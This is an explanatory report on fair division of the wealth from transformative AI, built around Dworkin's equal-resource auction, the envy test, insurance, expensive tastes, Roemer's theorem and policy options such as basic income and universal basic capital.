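# Sharing the gains from transformative AI among people who want different things

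## What is to be divided, and how claimants' preferences differ

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. If it arrives and people keep control of it, the world could become many times richer within a few years, and who should receive the new wealth would become one of the largest questions in politics. Philosophers and economists developed rules for fair division long before anyone worried about AI, and AI governance researchers have since added others. These rules all face the difficulty that the same share of resources, or the same chance at one, can be worth a great deal to one person and almost nothing to another.

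The comparison with the industrial revolution comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and most people who hear it underestimate the scale of change it implies. To show that scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives mass surveillance as an example of a change that could fall short of this standard even if it permanently weakened dissent under authoritarian governments.

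Economists prefer a numerical definition of transformative AI. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets the threshold at productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The evaluation group METR lists two other yardsticks for advanced AI more generally: $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10%. The profit figure is a poor guide to transformation, since ordinary technology companies have already earned about that much in a year.

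### Three things called "the gains"

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, complain that nobody has clearly defined "benefits" in debates about sharing them between countries. They have a point, since people who argue about the gains from AI may mean company profits, ownership of the machines, or the energy and raw materials that the machines make accessible.

An AI company's profits are the money it has left each year after paying its costs. They belong to its shareholders, and the company can promise part of them to someone else. Windfall profits here are annual profits of a single firm that equal roughly 1% or more of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. In today's world economy, that is more than $1 trillion.

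Productive capital is the stock of data centres, robots, factories and patents that generates profits. Who owns it matters more as wages become a smaller share of income. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek) summarises a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which labour's share of income approaches zero even though people keep some work. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) adds that income from capital has always been less evenly spread than income from wages, so a shift from wages to capital income would by itself widen inequality.

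Receiving income from capital is also different from controlling it. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare a monthly payment from the state with shares that carry votes in a company. The payment leaves citizens with only their votes at elections, whereas the shares also let them vote in the company. Governments have begun to discuss such shares. According to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026), one American proposal would have AI firms donate a stake of perhaps 1% to 5% to a public fund.

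The physical resources include land, minerals and energy on Earth and, in long-range proposals, resources in space. *How to Make the Future Better*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, mentions a billionfold increase in energy within the solar system, relative to the sunlight that reaches Earth. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate of 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> reachable stars. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the scenario's epilogue discusses what kind of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies.

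Others find the idea of owning galaxies silly. *On owning galaxies* blames a lack of imagination for the belief that property rights will survive the upheaval of transformative AI and that company shares will one day buy moons and galaxies. This doubt is reasonable, especially about claims to space, but it applies much less to the general problem of dividing resources, because the same questions come up over city land and desert.

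How much people's tastes matter depends on which of the three is being divided. Money lets each person buy what they like, so an equal division of money looks fair even among people who want very different things. But the supply of some physical things is fixed, and once everybody bids for the same few square kilometres, how well an equal share of money satisfies someone depends on what they want.

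### Resources, welfare and chance

A claimant is anyone with a claim of justice to part of the gains. If two claimants each receive $50,000 a year, and one has an illness that costs $30,000 a year to treat, are their shares equal?

Someone who counts only the money will answer yes, while someone who looks at the two lives will answer no. This is an old disagreement among egalitarians, who differ over whether to equalise resources, welfare, opportunities or capabilities (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Egalitarianism*, 2025). Two of these positions matter most for AI wealth. Resourcism is the view that justice concerns the resources people hold, not the satisfaction they get from them. A resourcist can still help the sick claimant by counting health as a resource. Welfarism is the view that justice concerns how well people's lives go, or how far their preferences are satisfied.

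Some welfarists want people to be equal in welfare. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who opposed welfarism, defined this view precisely as transferring resources among people "until no further transfer would leave them more equal in welfare" (quoted in Arneson, *Dworkin versus equality of welfare*). Other welfarists, such as utilitarians, want the largest total welfare and will accept an unequal division to get it.

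A division that involves chance can be equal in one sense and unequal in another. If two heirs toss a coin for a house, their prospects are equal before the toss, but afterwards one has a house and the other has nothing. Philosophers call a judgement ex ante if it considers people's prospects before chance has operated, and ex post if it considers what they end up with. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an urn that holds everybody's name. Each person draws a ticket and takes over the wealth of the person named on it. The poor gain on average and everyone's prospects are equal, but people who favour redistribution would mostly dislike the scheme, because it leaves the gap between rich and poor as wide as before and only changes who is rich and who is poor.

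Most of these quarrels can be avoided by looking for Pareto improvements, which are changes that make someone better off and no one worse off, by their own preferences. They usually come from voluntary trade. The moment of judgement matters here too, as insurance shows. Before any storm, a homeowner and an insurer can both improve their prospects by agreeing on a policy against lightning. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that it is too late for a deal once lightning has struck the house. Judged ex post, the policy nearly always leaves one side worse off, because either the homeowner has paid for cover that wasn't needed or the insurer has to pay for repairs.

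People can use the Pareto standard to decide which trades to welcome, but not who should own what at the start. That is a large gap, because if one person owns everything, no transfer away from that person counts as a Pareto improvement, however poor the rest are.

### Why satisfaction scores do not compare across people

Economists often write a person's preferences as a formula that gives each bundle of goods a score, called utility. The formula does not justify adding up different people's scores or comparing them to find who has the lowest.

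Adding scores across people is a problem because the scores have no common unit. An ordinal score only ranks bundles, so a bundle with a score of 6 is better for that person than one with a score of 3, but the size of the difference means nothing. With a cardinal score, the sizes of the differences also matter, and a person needs this information to choose between gambles. But the economist still chooses the unit. Multiplying all of one person's scores by a thousand would not change that person's choices, but it would make their preferences outweigh everyone else's in any sum across people.

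*Welfare Economics* recounts that most economists since the 1930s have followed Lionel Robbins, who held that no one can see into another person's mind, and then asks whether comparing people's welfare might be possible after all. Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* contrasts this with Amartya Sen's reply that a planner who ranks social outcomes may be justified in using, or even need, more information than people's own rankings, such as comparable measures of welfare or facts about what people are able to do and be.

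Sen's reply seems right for cases of severe need. We can see that a meal does more for a starving person than for a full one without a theory of utility. His reply helps much less when two well-fed people want different things from a galaxy.

Some writers respond to this difficulty by dropping welfarism altogether. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* leaves out utilitarianism and equality of welfare on the ground that a liberal has no basis for comparing one person's well-being with another's. A milder response is to score each person's outcomes from 0, for receiving nothing, to 1, for receiving everything on offer, and read the numbers in between as fractions of that person's own best outcome. This scale is convenient, and later calculations can use it, but it assumes that one person's getting everything they want counts for as much as another's, which is a moral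 decision that no observation of their choices could confirm.

### Five ways in which preferences differ

People want different goods. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the hypothetical example of a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin bearing Julius Caesar's portrait, and who can buy most of them because the other owners prefer the money. Such differences would persist even if resources were abundant. Some groups might want habitable planets while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space, some might care most about our own solar system, and some might want their resources soon while others are content to wait. A few wants allow no substitute, and *Stratified Utopia* gives the example of a believer who cares about Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges and would not accept an equivalent site elsewhere.

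Even people who want the same good can differ in how fast its value falls as they get more of it. A want is satiable if a limited amount of resources satisfies it fully or almost fully. For example, a second umbrella is worth less than the first, and a tenth is worth almost nothing. Linear preferences are at the other extreme, where each further unit is worth as much as the last. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible values money linearly if the cost per life is constant. Selfish wants can be linear too. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* accepts that extra floor space in a mansion soon stops mattering, but argues that extra years of life may keep mattering.

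Some argue that great wealth will push everyone towards linear wants, since people satisfy their satiable wants first and then have only linear ones left to spend on. Forethought accepts this logic but doubts that the spending will be generous. Its rough calculation is that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which yields $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion, or about 6% of that income. This is weak evidence about people a million times richer, but it does count against assuming that the rich run out of ways to spend money on themselves.

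Claimants also differ in their attitude to risk. A farmer sells wheat at a fixed price months before the harvest because a bad price could ruin the farm, and a speculator takes on the risk for a higher expected return. Bostrom and colleagues think most people are like the farmer when it comes to power, and would much rather have certain control of their own life than a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. Caution often follows from diminishing returns. Suppose someone's satisfaction is the square root of their money, and they judge gambles by average satisfaction. A coin toss for $10,000 is worth $5,000 on average, but they would value it the same as a certain $2,500, because both give an average satisfaction of 50. Diminishing returns don't fully determine someone's attitude to risk, though, since some people hate gambling for its own sake and others enjoy it.

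People also need different amounts of resources to reach the same satisfaction. One diner is happy with rice and beans, while another is miserable without oysters. The second diner has an expensive taste, a preference that takes more resources than usual to satisfy to a given degree. At the opposite extreme is what philosophers call a super-beneficiary, a being that gains far more welfare from each unit of resources than a human does. This difference is the hardest to establish because it requires comparing satisfaction between people, which Robbins and Arrow rejected. An observer can establish only how much each person needs to get everything they want.

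Finally, some wants are about what other people do with their shares. In an example from Forethought, Annie wants people to recycle and Bob hates litter, so he starts recycling in return for her promise to stop littering. Other wants of this kind are competitive, such as wanting a bigger house than the neighbours. *Stratified Utopia* notes that a contest over rank wastes resources, because both sides spend more and neither moves up. Such wants also make Pareto improvements harder to find, because a gift to one neighbour, which would ordinarily harm nobody, makes the other worse off.

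### Ana, Ben and Cara

A small example can show most of these differences. It has 100 units of resources, 10 near Earth and 90 far away. This split follows *Stratified Utopia*, in which people with everyday human values mostly want resources that are close in space and time, while people with more unusual values, such as maximising total well-being, can use distant galaxies just as well. The example has three claimants, who always appear two at a time.

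| Claimant | Satisfaction | Score with all 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | the square root of her near units | √10, about 3.16 |
| Ben | his total units, near and far | 100 |
| Cara | 1 if she holds at least 80 units of any kind, otherwise 0 | 1 |

Ana wants a good life close to home. Far units are worth nothing to her, and each near unit adds less than the one before. Ben has a linear preference, so each unit adds as much as the last, wherever it is. Cara has a single project that, like a bridge, is useless until it is complete, so 79 units are worth no more to her than none.

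The scores in the last column can only be used to compare outcomes for the same person. For the reasons given above, Ben's 100 does not show that he would be happier than Cara. All three judge a gamble by multiplying the score of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. None of them cares what the others do with their shares, so the example leaves out envy, rivalry and moral disapproval, and is easier than real cases.

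This report will consider how these claimants would fare under four rules for dividing the gains. Equal division gives every claimant the same amount of resources or, in one version, the same budget to bid with at an auction. A lottery gives every claimant the same chance of winning the whole stock or a large block of it. Under a windfall clause, AI firms pledge to give away part of any windfall profits they later make. Allocation by benefit sends resources to whoever would gain most from them, in some versions after setting aside a guaranteed minimum for everyone.

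## Equal division of resources: the auction, the envy test and insurance

The simplest way to divide resources equally is to give everyone the same amount of each resource. Ana and Ben would each get 5 of the 10 near units and 45 of the 90 far ones. This is wasteful, because Ana has no use for her far units and Ben would gladly give up his near units to get them. Ronald Dworkin defended a better kind of equal division in "What Is Equality? Part 2", a 1981 article that is still the strongest case for resourcism. He argued that people have equal shares if they hold what they would have bought at an auction in which everyone started with the same money. This was a surprising argument for an egalitarian to make, because people more often blame markets for inequality.

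### The shipwreck auction

Dworkin's story begins with shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island where resources are plentiful and no rescue will come for years. The survivors accept that none of them has a prior right to anything and that everyone should have an equal share. They then have to work out what an equal share is.

They can't simply count things out. The island may have fewer milking cows than people, and some fields are better than others. Identical piles could be unfair even if they were possible. Dworkin imagines that someone trades the whole stock to a neighbouring island for plovers' eggs and old claret, and gives every survivor the same amount of each. Nobody would prefer another pile, since the piles are all the same, but a survivor who hates plovers' eggs can still complain that this selection of goods suits the others better. An auction deals with both problems, because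 the bids decide what goes into each share. It runs like this:

1. One survivor acts as auctioneer and gives everybody the same number of clamshells, say 100. Nobody wants shells for their own sake, so they serve only as money.
2. The auctioneer lists the island's goods as separate lots. Anyone can ask for a smaller lot, such as half a field.
3. The auctioneer names a price for every lot, and the survivors say what they would buy.
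4. If several people want the same lot, its price rises. If nobody wants it, its price falls.
5. The auction ends when every lot has exactly one buyer and nobody wants to run it again with different bids or different lots.

A division passes the envy test if no claimant would prefer another claimant's bundle to their own. The auction's result passes because everyone had 100 shells, so each survivor could have bought any neighbour's bundle but chose something else. The test does not measure jealousy, so a division can pass even if a survivor resents a neighbour's success, as long as that survivor would refuse to swap bundles.

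The auction's prices matter as much as the envy test because they measure what other people give up when someone takes a resource. Suppose one survivor wants a rocky hilltop for watching the stars, and nobody else has any use for it. The stargazer gets it for a shell or two and has nearly the whole budget left. If eight farmers want a meadow by the stream, its price rises until only one of them is still bidding, and the winner pays roughly what the keenest loser would have paid. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* describes this measure as opportunity cost and says that the value of a person's share should reflect what everyone else loses by being denied it. The measure makes sense only because the budgets are equal, since a high bid in an ordinary market may show only that the bidder is rich.

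A market can clear at more than one set of prices, as Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2019) shows with a small numerical example. Two auctions among the same people could therefore end in different divisions, both free of envy, and someone who did better in one would have no argument for insisting on it. It is also not obvious that equal budgets must lead to private property. In *Dworkin's Equality of Resources Beyond Private Property*, Jarrett accepts equality of resources as the goal but argues that common ownership fits it better.

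### Why an equal-income market is efficient and free of envy

Dworkin borrowed the envy test from economics. According to Thomson, in *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007), the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen spent a few pages on the test in 1953 and said that it came out of conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest. The *Editors' Note* to a later essay by the economist Hal Varian instead credits the idea to Varian and to Duncan Foley, another economist, who published it in 1967.

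The central result concerns the equal-income market, in which all claimants start with the same budget and prices adjust until everything is sold. Under the right assumptions, such a market always has an outcome that is both free of envy and efficient, meaning that no Pareto improvement is left to make. The assumptions are these:

- The stock of goods is fixed, and people can divide each good as finely as they like.
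- Each person cares only about their own bundle.
- Preferences are continuous, so a tiny change in a bundle never makes a sudden difference.
- Preferences are monotonic, so more of every good is always better.
- Preferences are convex, so a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of the two.

The proof is short apart from its hardest step, which is to show that suitable prices exist. Economists do this with a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some set of prices makes demand equal supply for every good at once.

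Suppose *n* people each have a budget of 1. Nobody envies anyone, because every bundle costs 1 and each person could have bought any of them. The outcome is also efficient. Suppose another division of the same goods made someone better off and no one worse off. The new bundle of the person who gains must cost more than 1, or that person would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least 1, because anyone whose new bundle cost less could have bought it, spent the change on a little more of everything, and done better than they did. So the new bundles cost more than *n* in total. But they contain the same goods as the old bundles, which cost exactly *n*, so no such division exists.

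The argument for efficiency works for any competitive market, however unequal the budgets. Equal budgets are needed only to remove envy. Convexity matters for the existence of prices, and Thomson cites Varian's *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (1974) for the finding that without convexity there may be no division that is both efficient and envy-free.

### Ana, Ben and Cara at the auction

Ana and Ben each get a budget of 1. Ana spends all of hers on near units. Ben buys whichever kind is cheaper, since he values both the same. If near units were cheaper, nobody would buy the far ones. If both kinds cost the same, spending both budgets on the 100 units would mean a price of 1/50 each, and Ana would try to buy 50 near units when only 10 exist. Near units must therefore cost more, so Ben buys only far ones. The market clears when near units cost 1/10 and far units cost 1/90. Ana then buys all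 10 near units and Ben buys all 90 far ones.

| Division | Ana's bundle | Ana's satisfaction | Ben's bundle | Ben's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical piles | 5 near, 45 far | √5, about 2.24 | 5 near, 45 far | 50 |
| Equal-income market | 10 near | √10, about 3.16 | 90 far | 90 |

Both do better than with identical piles. Neither envies the other, since Ben's bundle would give Ana a satisfaction of 0 and Ana's would give Ben only 10. Ben gets many more units than Ana, but his far units deprive her of nothing she wants, which is why his budget buys so many. The price of near units is a less exact measure of what Ana's purchases deprive Ben of. She pays more per unit than he would have bid, because she has nothing else to spend her budget on.

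Other divisions pass the envy test too. Ana could hold any number of near units from 5 to 10, with everything else going to Ben, and the division would still be efficient and free of envy. At the bottom of this range, Ben has 95 units and Ana has gained nothing over identical piles. The market outcome happens to be the division in the range that is best for Ana. With many claimants, most of the range disappears. As Thomson explains, Varian showed in 1976 that if preferences are smooth and vary enough across a very large population, the efficient and envy-free divisions are approximately those that an equal-income market produces.

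Unless Ben and Cara can trade chances of getting the units, no division of the 100 units between them is both efficient and free of envy. Only two divisions are efficient. Either Ben holds everything and Cara envies him, or Cara holds exactly the 80 units she needs and Ben, with 20, envies her. The theorem does not apply to them because Cara's satisfaction jumps at 80 units and is flat everywhere else, which violates the theorem's assumptions of continuity and monotonicity.

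### Luck and insurance

Even if the auction works perfectly, the resulting division passes the envy test only for a while. *Dworkin on equality of resources*, Michael Green's course notes at Pomona College, lists what Dworkin expected to upset the division afterwards: accidents and differences in skill, health and desire to work. Differences in desire to work are the easiest to deal with, because a person's bundle includes the work they do. If one survivor gets rich by farming sixteen hours a day, neighbours who would rather work less don't want that bundle.

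Dworkin separated two kinds of luck. Option luck is the outcome of a gamble whose risk the person could have foreseen and declined, as when someone buys shares and they rise. Brute luck is the outcome of other risks, as when a meteorite hits a house. Dworkin would let people keep what they win or lose by option luck. A neighbour who refused to gamble didn't want the winner's bundle when it still included the risk, and so has no complaint after the win. Dworkin also argued that if winners had to share with losers, nobody would gamble, and both would lose a kind of life they prefer.

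This argument is too hasty for dangerous activities, in which someone could lose their legs. *Egalitarianism, option luck* considers a compromise in which everyone who takes up a risky activity pays a special tax, and the revenue goes to those who are harmed. The scheme sounds sensible for smoking or mountaineering, but for small bets it amounts to a ban because it cancels the winnings.

Brute luck is the main problem for the envy test, and Dworkin answers it with insurance. Suppose 1,000 people each have $50,000 a year, and an illness will strike 10 of them at random and cost $30,000 a year per patient to treat. If the insurer makes no profit, full cover costs each person $300 a year and leaves them with $49,700 after any treatment, whether they are sick or healthy. Someone who turns down the policy and falls ill has had bad option luck, because they chose to run the risk.

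However, nobody can buy cover against a disability they already have, since no insurer would sell it for less than it would pay out. So Dworkin asks how much cover people would have bought, on average, if everyone had equal resources and the same chance of having the disability. The state then collects those premiums as a tax and pays the benefits to the people who have the disability.

Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2022) gives two objections to hypothetical insurance. Nobody chose the policy, so it is hard to see why its terms should bind anyone, and the payouts may be too low. The low payouts are the more serious problem. Suppose a person has an even chance of an untreatable disability that halves the satisfaction they get from any amount of money. They have 100 units to spread over the two possible futures. Their satisfaction is the square root of their money if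 they are healthy and half the square root if they are disabled. An equal split gives an average satisfaction of about 5.30. The best plan puts 80 units in the healthy future and 20 in the disabled one, and gives about 5.59. This buyer would do the reverse of ordinary insurance and move money from the disabled future to the healthy one.

Hypothetical insurance therefore works well when money can repair the damage, for example by buying a wheelchair or a course of treatment, and badly when it can't. Even where it works well, it may not pass the envy test. Green's notes point out that Dworkin could have kept raising payments to disabled people until none of them would swap bundles with anyone else. He chose to imitate insurance instead, and Pomona College's notes argue that raising payments this way would have fitted the rest of his theory better. It would also have been very expensive, since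 there might be no sum large enough for someone in constant pain.

### Talent, and a rival to the envy test

Differences in talent cause more problems for the envy test than differences in taste. Suppose Farah can make 10 crates of food in a day and Gus can make only 1. Farah would give up 8 crates for a day off, while Gus would give up 2. It is efficient for Farah to work and for Gus to rest. But Farah will envy Gus, who has the day off, unless she gets at least 9 of the 10 crates, and Gus will envy Farah if she gets more than 6. Any division therefore leaves at least one of them envious. According to Thomson, the main limitation of the envy test is that such failures can occur as soon as people differ in productivity, even if all the standard assumptions about preferences hold.

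One response is to put talent into the auction. Farah's day is worth 10 crates and Gus's is worth 1, so if they share the total equally, each has a budget of 5.5 crates. Gus buys his own day off for 1 crate and has 4.5 left. Farah's day off would cost her 10, more than she has, so she works all day and gets 5.5 crates for work that she wouldn't freely do for less than 8. People with valuable skills would have to pay more than others for their own free time. Philosophers call this the slavery of the talented, and Arneson's (1989) *Equality and equal opportunity for welfare* uses it as an argument against equality of resources.

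Dworkin rejected the labour auction for this reason. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) disputes the claims that the talented would envy the untalented and that the auction would enslave the talented in particular. The article concludes that by retreating from the envy test, Dworkin leaves an inequality between the two groups that egalitarians cannot justify. Farah envies Gus in the example, so Dworkin's fear was at least sometimes right. But if Farah keeps everything she makes, Gus envies her, and Dworkin still had to address that envy.

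That answer was more insurance. The imaginary buyers know their own tastes and talents but not what income those talents will earn, and they can insure against earning too little. Suppose 1 person in 100 can earn $1 million a year and the other 99 can earn $40,000. A policy that guaranteed everyone the average income of $49,600 would give each of the 99 another $9,600, but it would charge the top earner $950,400, who would have to take the top job to pay it. Dworkin thought that buyers would refuse such a policy and settle for a modest guarantee. A guarantee of $41,000 would cost the top earner $99,000, which they could still pay if they took a less lucrative job. In practice this means an income tax that pays for a minimum income. How high the minimum should be depends on how much buyers fear being tied to one job compared with living on low pay, which cannot be determined from the theory.

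In 1978, Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed a different test that works better when people differ in talent. A division is egalitarian-equivalent if there is one bundle, the reference bundle, that every claimant values exactly as much as their own. Farah and Gus's division passes if Farah works and gets 9 crates while Gus rests and gets 1, because each values their own bundle exactly as much as a day off with 1 crate. Gus still envies Farah, but the division is efficient.

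The weakness of this test is that, unlike the envy test, it requires someone to choose a reference bundle. If the bundle is a working day with 6 crates, Farah must work for 6 crates and is worse off than if she rested and had nothing, so the slavery of the talented returns. The choice also matters for Ana and Ben. A natural reference bundle for them is a fixed fraction of the whole stock. The fraction that works is 10/11, which gives Ana about 9.1 near units and Ben the other 90.9 units, close to the market outcome. But a reference bundle of 1 near unit and 98 far ones would justify giving Ana only 1 near unit and Ben the other 99 units, since Ana places no value on far units.

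### Who should pay for expensive tastes

The auction gives no extra shells to people with expensive tastes. Dworkin's example is Louis, who trains himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs to be as content as everyone else. Equality of welfare would require the others to pay for this, and hardly anyone thinks they should. John Rawls had already argued that citizens help to form their own preferences and must accept the expense of satisfying them. Dworkin likewise concluded that justice concerns the resources people have, and that people are responsible for their own tastes.

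Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agreed that Louis should get nothing extra but thought Dworkin had the wrong reason. For Cohen, the reason is that Louis chose his taste. In Cohen's main counterexample, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which he can't afford. Paul hates fishing and can't help it. Their shares pass the envy test, because Paul has enough money to go fishing as often as Fred does. Cohen thought an egalitarian should still subsidise Paul's photography, since Paul's life is much less pleasant than Fred's through no choice of his own. The same goes for people who need more fuel in winter because they feel the cold more than others.

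Arneson had separately reached a similar view, that justice requires equal opportunity for welfare. People should face sets of options, pictured as decision trees, that offer equally good prospects of satisfying their preferences. If they then become unequal through choices for which they are responsible, nobody owes them compensation. Under this rule, Louis gets no extra money, but Paul does.

Disability is a problem for every theory concerned only with welfare, including Arneson's. Tiny Tim, the cheerful disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, may be happier than most people and have better prospects of happiness, yet few egalitarians would refuse him a wheelchair for that reason. Amartya Sen had used such cases in a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", to argue that justice should be concerned with capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. On this view, Tiny Tim has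 a claim to a wheelchair because he can't walk, however happy he is.

Cohen accepted the wheelchair case but added another case that counts against resourcism. A man can move his arms better than most people, but he suffers severe pain afterwards unless he takes an expensive medicine. He lacks no ability, at least if ability is distinct from welfare. If society should still pay for the medicine, the reason must be the pain itself. Cohen therefore wanted people to have equal access to "advantage", which includes both resources and welfare.

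This mixed standard gives a sensible answer in the case of Jude, who had very modest wants until he read Hemingway and wanted to watch bullfights. He now needs more money than before to be as content as others, but still less than they need. Equal opportunity for welfare would keep him poor because he could have avoided the new taste, while the auction would give him a full share. Cohen would give Jude enough to travel to Spain, but somewhat less than the normal income.

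Dworkin had already made a partial concession to people like Paul. He would treat a craving that someone wishes they didn't have as a handicap and let the insurance scheme cover it, but he would not compensate people for tastes they endorse. He later added in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) that most tastes are bound up with judgements about what is worth having. A music lover doesn't feel unlucky to find Mozart beautiful and would not want a pill to cure it, so it would be strange for them to ask for compensation as though for an injury.

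Cohen had anticipated this argument and had a good reply. Such a person can regret that the taste is expensive without regretting the taste itself, and its price depends on supply and on what other people want, which the person can't control. Cohen also pointed out that some people with cravings never reflect on them enough to wish them away, and that it would be unfair to deny them help for that reason. It matters which preferences the test uses, and *Reformulating Equality of Resources* attributes much of economists' confusion about the theory to Dworkin's lack of precision on this point.

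A resourcist can still answer that prices reflect other people's equal claims. If film is expensive because many people want the materials used to make it, subsidizing Paul leaves less for them. This is a fair point about who bears the cost, but it doesn't show that Paul should bear all of it, and Cohen has the stronger argument on the principle. An egalitarian who compensates people for the bad luck of a weak heart needs a reason to ignore other bad luck that makes a life go worse.

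Dworkin's theory is much easier to apply than Cohen's, which would require a government to find out who chose their tastes and who could still unlearn them. Cohen joked about a visit from the "Ministry of Equality" to ask whether anyone in the house is unusually happy. Cohen also admitted having no systematic account of what counts as an advantage or how to compare one person's total with another's. For Cohen, intrusive questions are a reason to pursue equality less far, not to define it differently. A government could also help people like Paul without asking how they came by their hobbies, for instance through Cohen's example of a subsidised community leisure centre.

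### Roemer's theorem

The economist John Roemer tried to show that resourcists can't keep welfare out of their theory. *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare* (Roemer, 1986) sets out axioms that any rule for equalising resources should meet. It then proves that, across a large class of economies, the only rule that meets them all is the one that gives everyone the same utility.

Suppose two people share 100 sacks of corn. The first gets 1 unit of satisfaction from each sack, and the second gets a quarter of a unit. If each gets 50 sacks, the first has 50 units of satisfaction and the second has 12.5. Roemer's rule gives 20 sacks to the first person and 80 to the second, so each has 20 units, which is the same division a welfarist who wanted equality would choose.

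Most of the axioms look harmless. The rule must be efficient, treat people with the same utility function alike, and leave nobody worse off when the stock of resources grows. The axiom that resourcists reject is a consistency condition. Suppose the rule divides both corn and a brain chemical that affects how much people enjoy corn. The same situation can be redescribed by counting the chemical each person received as part of that person's make-up, so that only the corn is left to divide. The consistency axiom requires the rule to give each person the same amount of corn under both descriptions.

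With this axiom, Roemer can treat any difference in people's capacity for satisfaction as a difference in some hidden resource. On this view, a person who gets little satisfaction from corn has less of that resource, and extra corn makes up for it. Resourcists should object to this step. Someone might get little satisfaction from corn because of a stomach disease, or because they have taught themselves to despise everything but oysters. Dworkin would compensate the first person but not the second, whereas a rule that satisfies the axiom must treat them the same if their utility functions for corn are the same.

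Scanlon (1986) called the theorem "striking", though he titled his reply *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare: A Forced Marriage?* Cohen remarked that one can call an unlucky utility function a shortage of resources, but not if one wants to contrast equality of resources with equality of welfare. The theorem does put pressure on resourcists, who already count poor health as a shortage of resources and need a principled reason to stop there, but it doesn't force them to go further.

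Roemer's rule also needs information that the auction doesn't. In the corn example both people want more corn, so their preferences rank every possible share in the same order. Thomson recommends equal division in such a case, because a theory based only on preferences contains no information about how intensely anyone enjoys anything. To move 30 sacks from one person to the other, Roemer has to know that a sack does four times as much for the first as for the second, a kind of comparison that Robbins and Arrow thought nobody could make.

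## Equal shares of AI wealth: what a share contains and who receives one

In Dworkin's thought experiment, shipwreck survivors use an auction to divide an island that nobody owns, and no one joins them afterward. AI wealth is harder to divide equally because companies own most of the machinery that will produce it, the income will arrive every year, and new people will keep appearing after any division. A rule of equal shares has to specify what people receive, which could be anything from a monthly payment to a galaxy, and who is entitled to a share.

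### Cash, a public fund or capital of one's own

Suppose a government raises a fixed part of national income in tax and wants every citizen to benefit equally. It could pay everyone a universal basic income in cash, or provide free services such as housing and food. It could also buy company shares. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns the shares and may pay out the dividends, as Alaska's fund does. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves.

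Trammell and Ho rank most of these policies by how much control they give citizens over capital. They add two extremes: people living on gifts from robot owners, and people owning actual machines that they can switch off.

| Policy | What citizens control |
|---|---|
| Gifts from the rich | Nothing |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The same votes, in a state that also votes as a shareholder |
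| Universal basic capital | Their own dividends and shareholder votes |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines that each owner can direct, shut down or destroy |

The order is only rough. A large public fund that uses its votes aggressively may restrain a company better than millions of small shareholders who never coordinate. Shares without votes also give their owners little say.

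Control over capital matters because payments to citizens might stop. After the Industrial Revolution, city life and literacy made it easier for workers to organise, and they could strike if governments refused them the vote. If robots do all the work, striking would give people no leverage, and a state might eventually abandon people it no longer needs. Citizens with kill switches could still strike by turning off capital. Trammell and Ho think the fear of abandonment may be too fatalistic, because nearly every developed country already supports many elderly and disabled people whose labour earns little. That is some comfort, but pensioners vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners. A small group of owners supporting everyone else would not have these reasons to keep paying.

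Even if control is valuable, the state could hand out cash and let people buy as much control as they want. A cautious person could buy bonds, someone who cares how companies behave could pay a little extra for voting shares, and a third person could buy a farm. The same reasoning applies to Dworkin's choice of an auction over identical piles, and it is a good reason to prefer cash when people's wants differ.

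There are three reasons to give people capital anyway. They might save too little because they grew up able to live on wages. The state might manage investments more cheaply than millions of individuals. The best reason is that widely held capital also protects people other than its owners. Suppose a million citizens each own one voting share and would each sell it for $20 more than the income from it is worth. If nearly all of them sell, a few buyers gain control of the economy, and every citizen loses the equivalent of $1,000. No single sale makes much difference, so everyone sells and ends up $980 worse off. Free choice with equal budgets gives a bad result here because each person's choice affects the others, and the theorem about equal-income markets assumes there are no such effects.

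### Public stakes and national dividends

The public stakes under discussion in 2026 are small. Under the American proposal, AI firms would donate 1% to 5% of their shares to a public fund. The Trump administration was reportedly being offered a 5% stake in OpenAI by the company, according to the stockbroker Webull. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier proposed a form of universal basic capital that would distribute a small share of the wealth AI generates.

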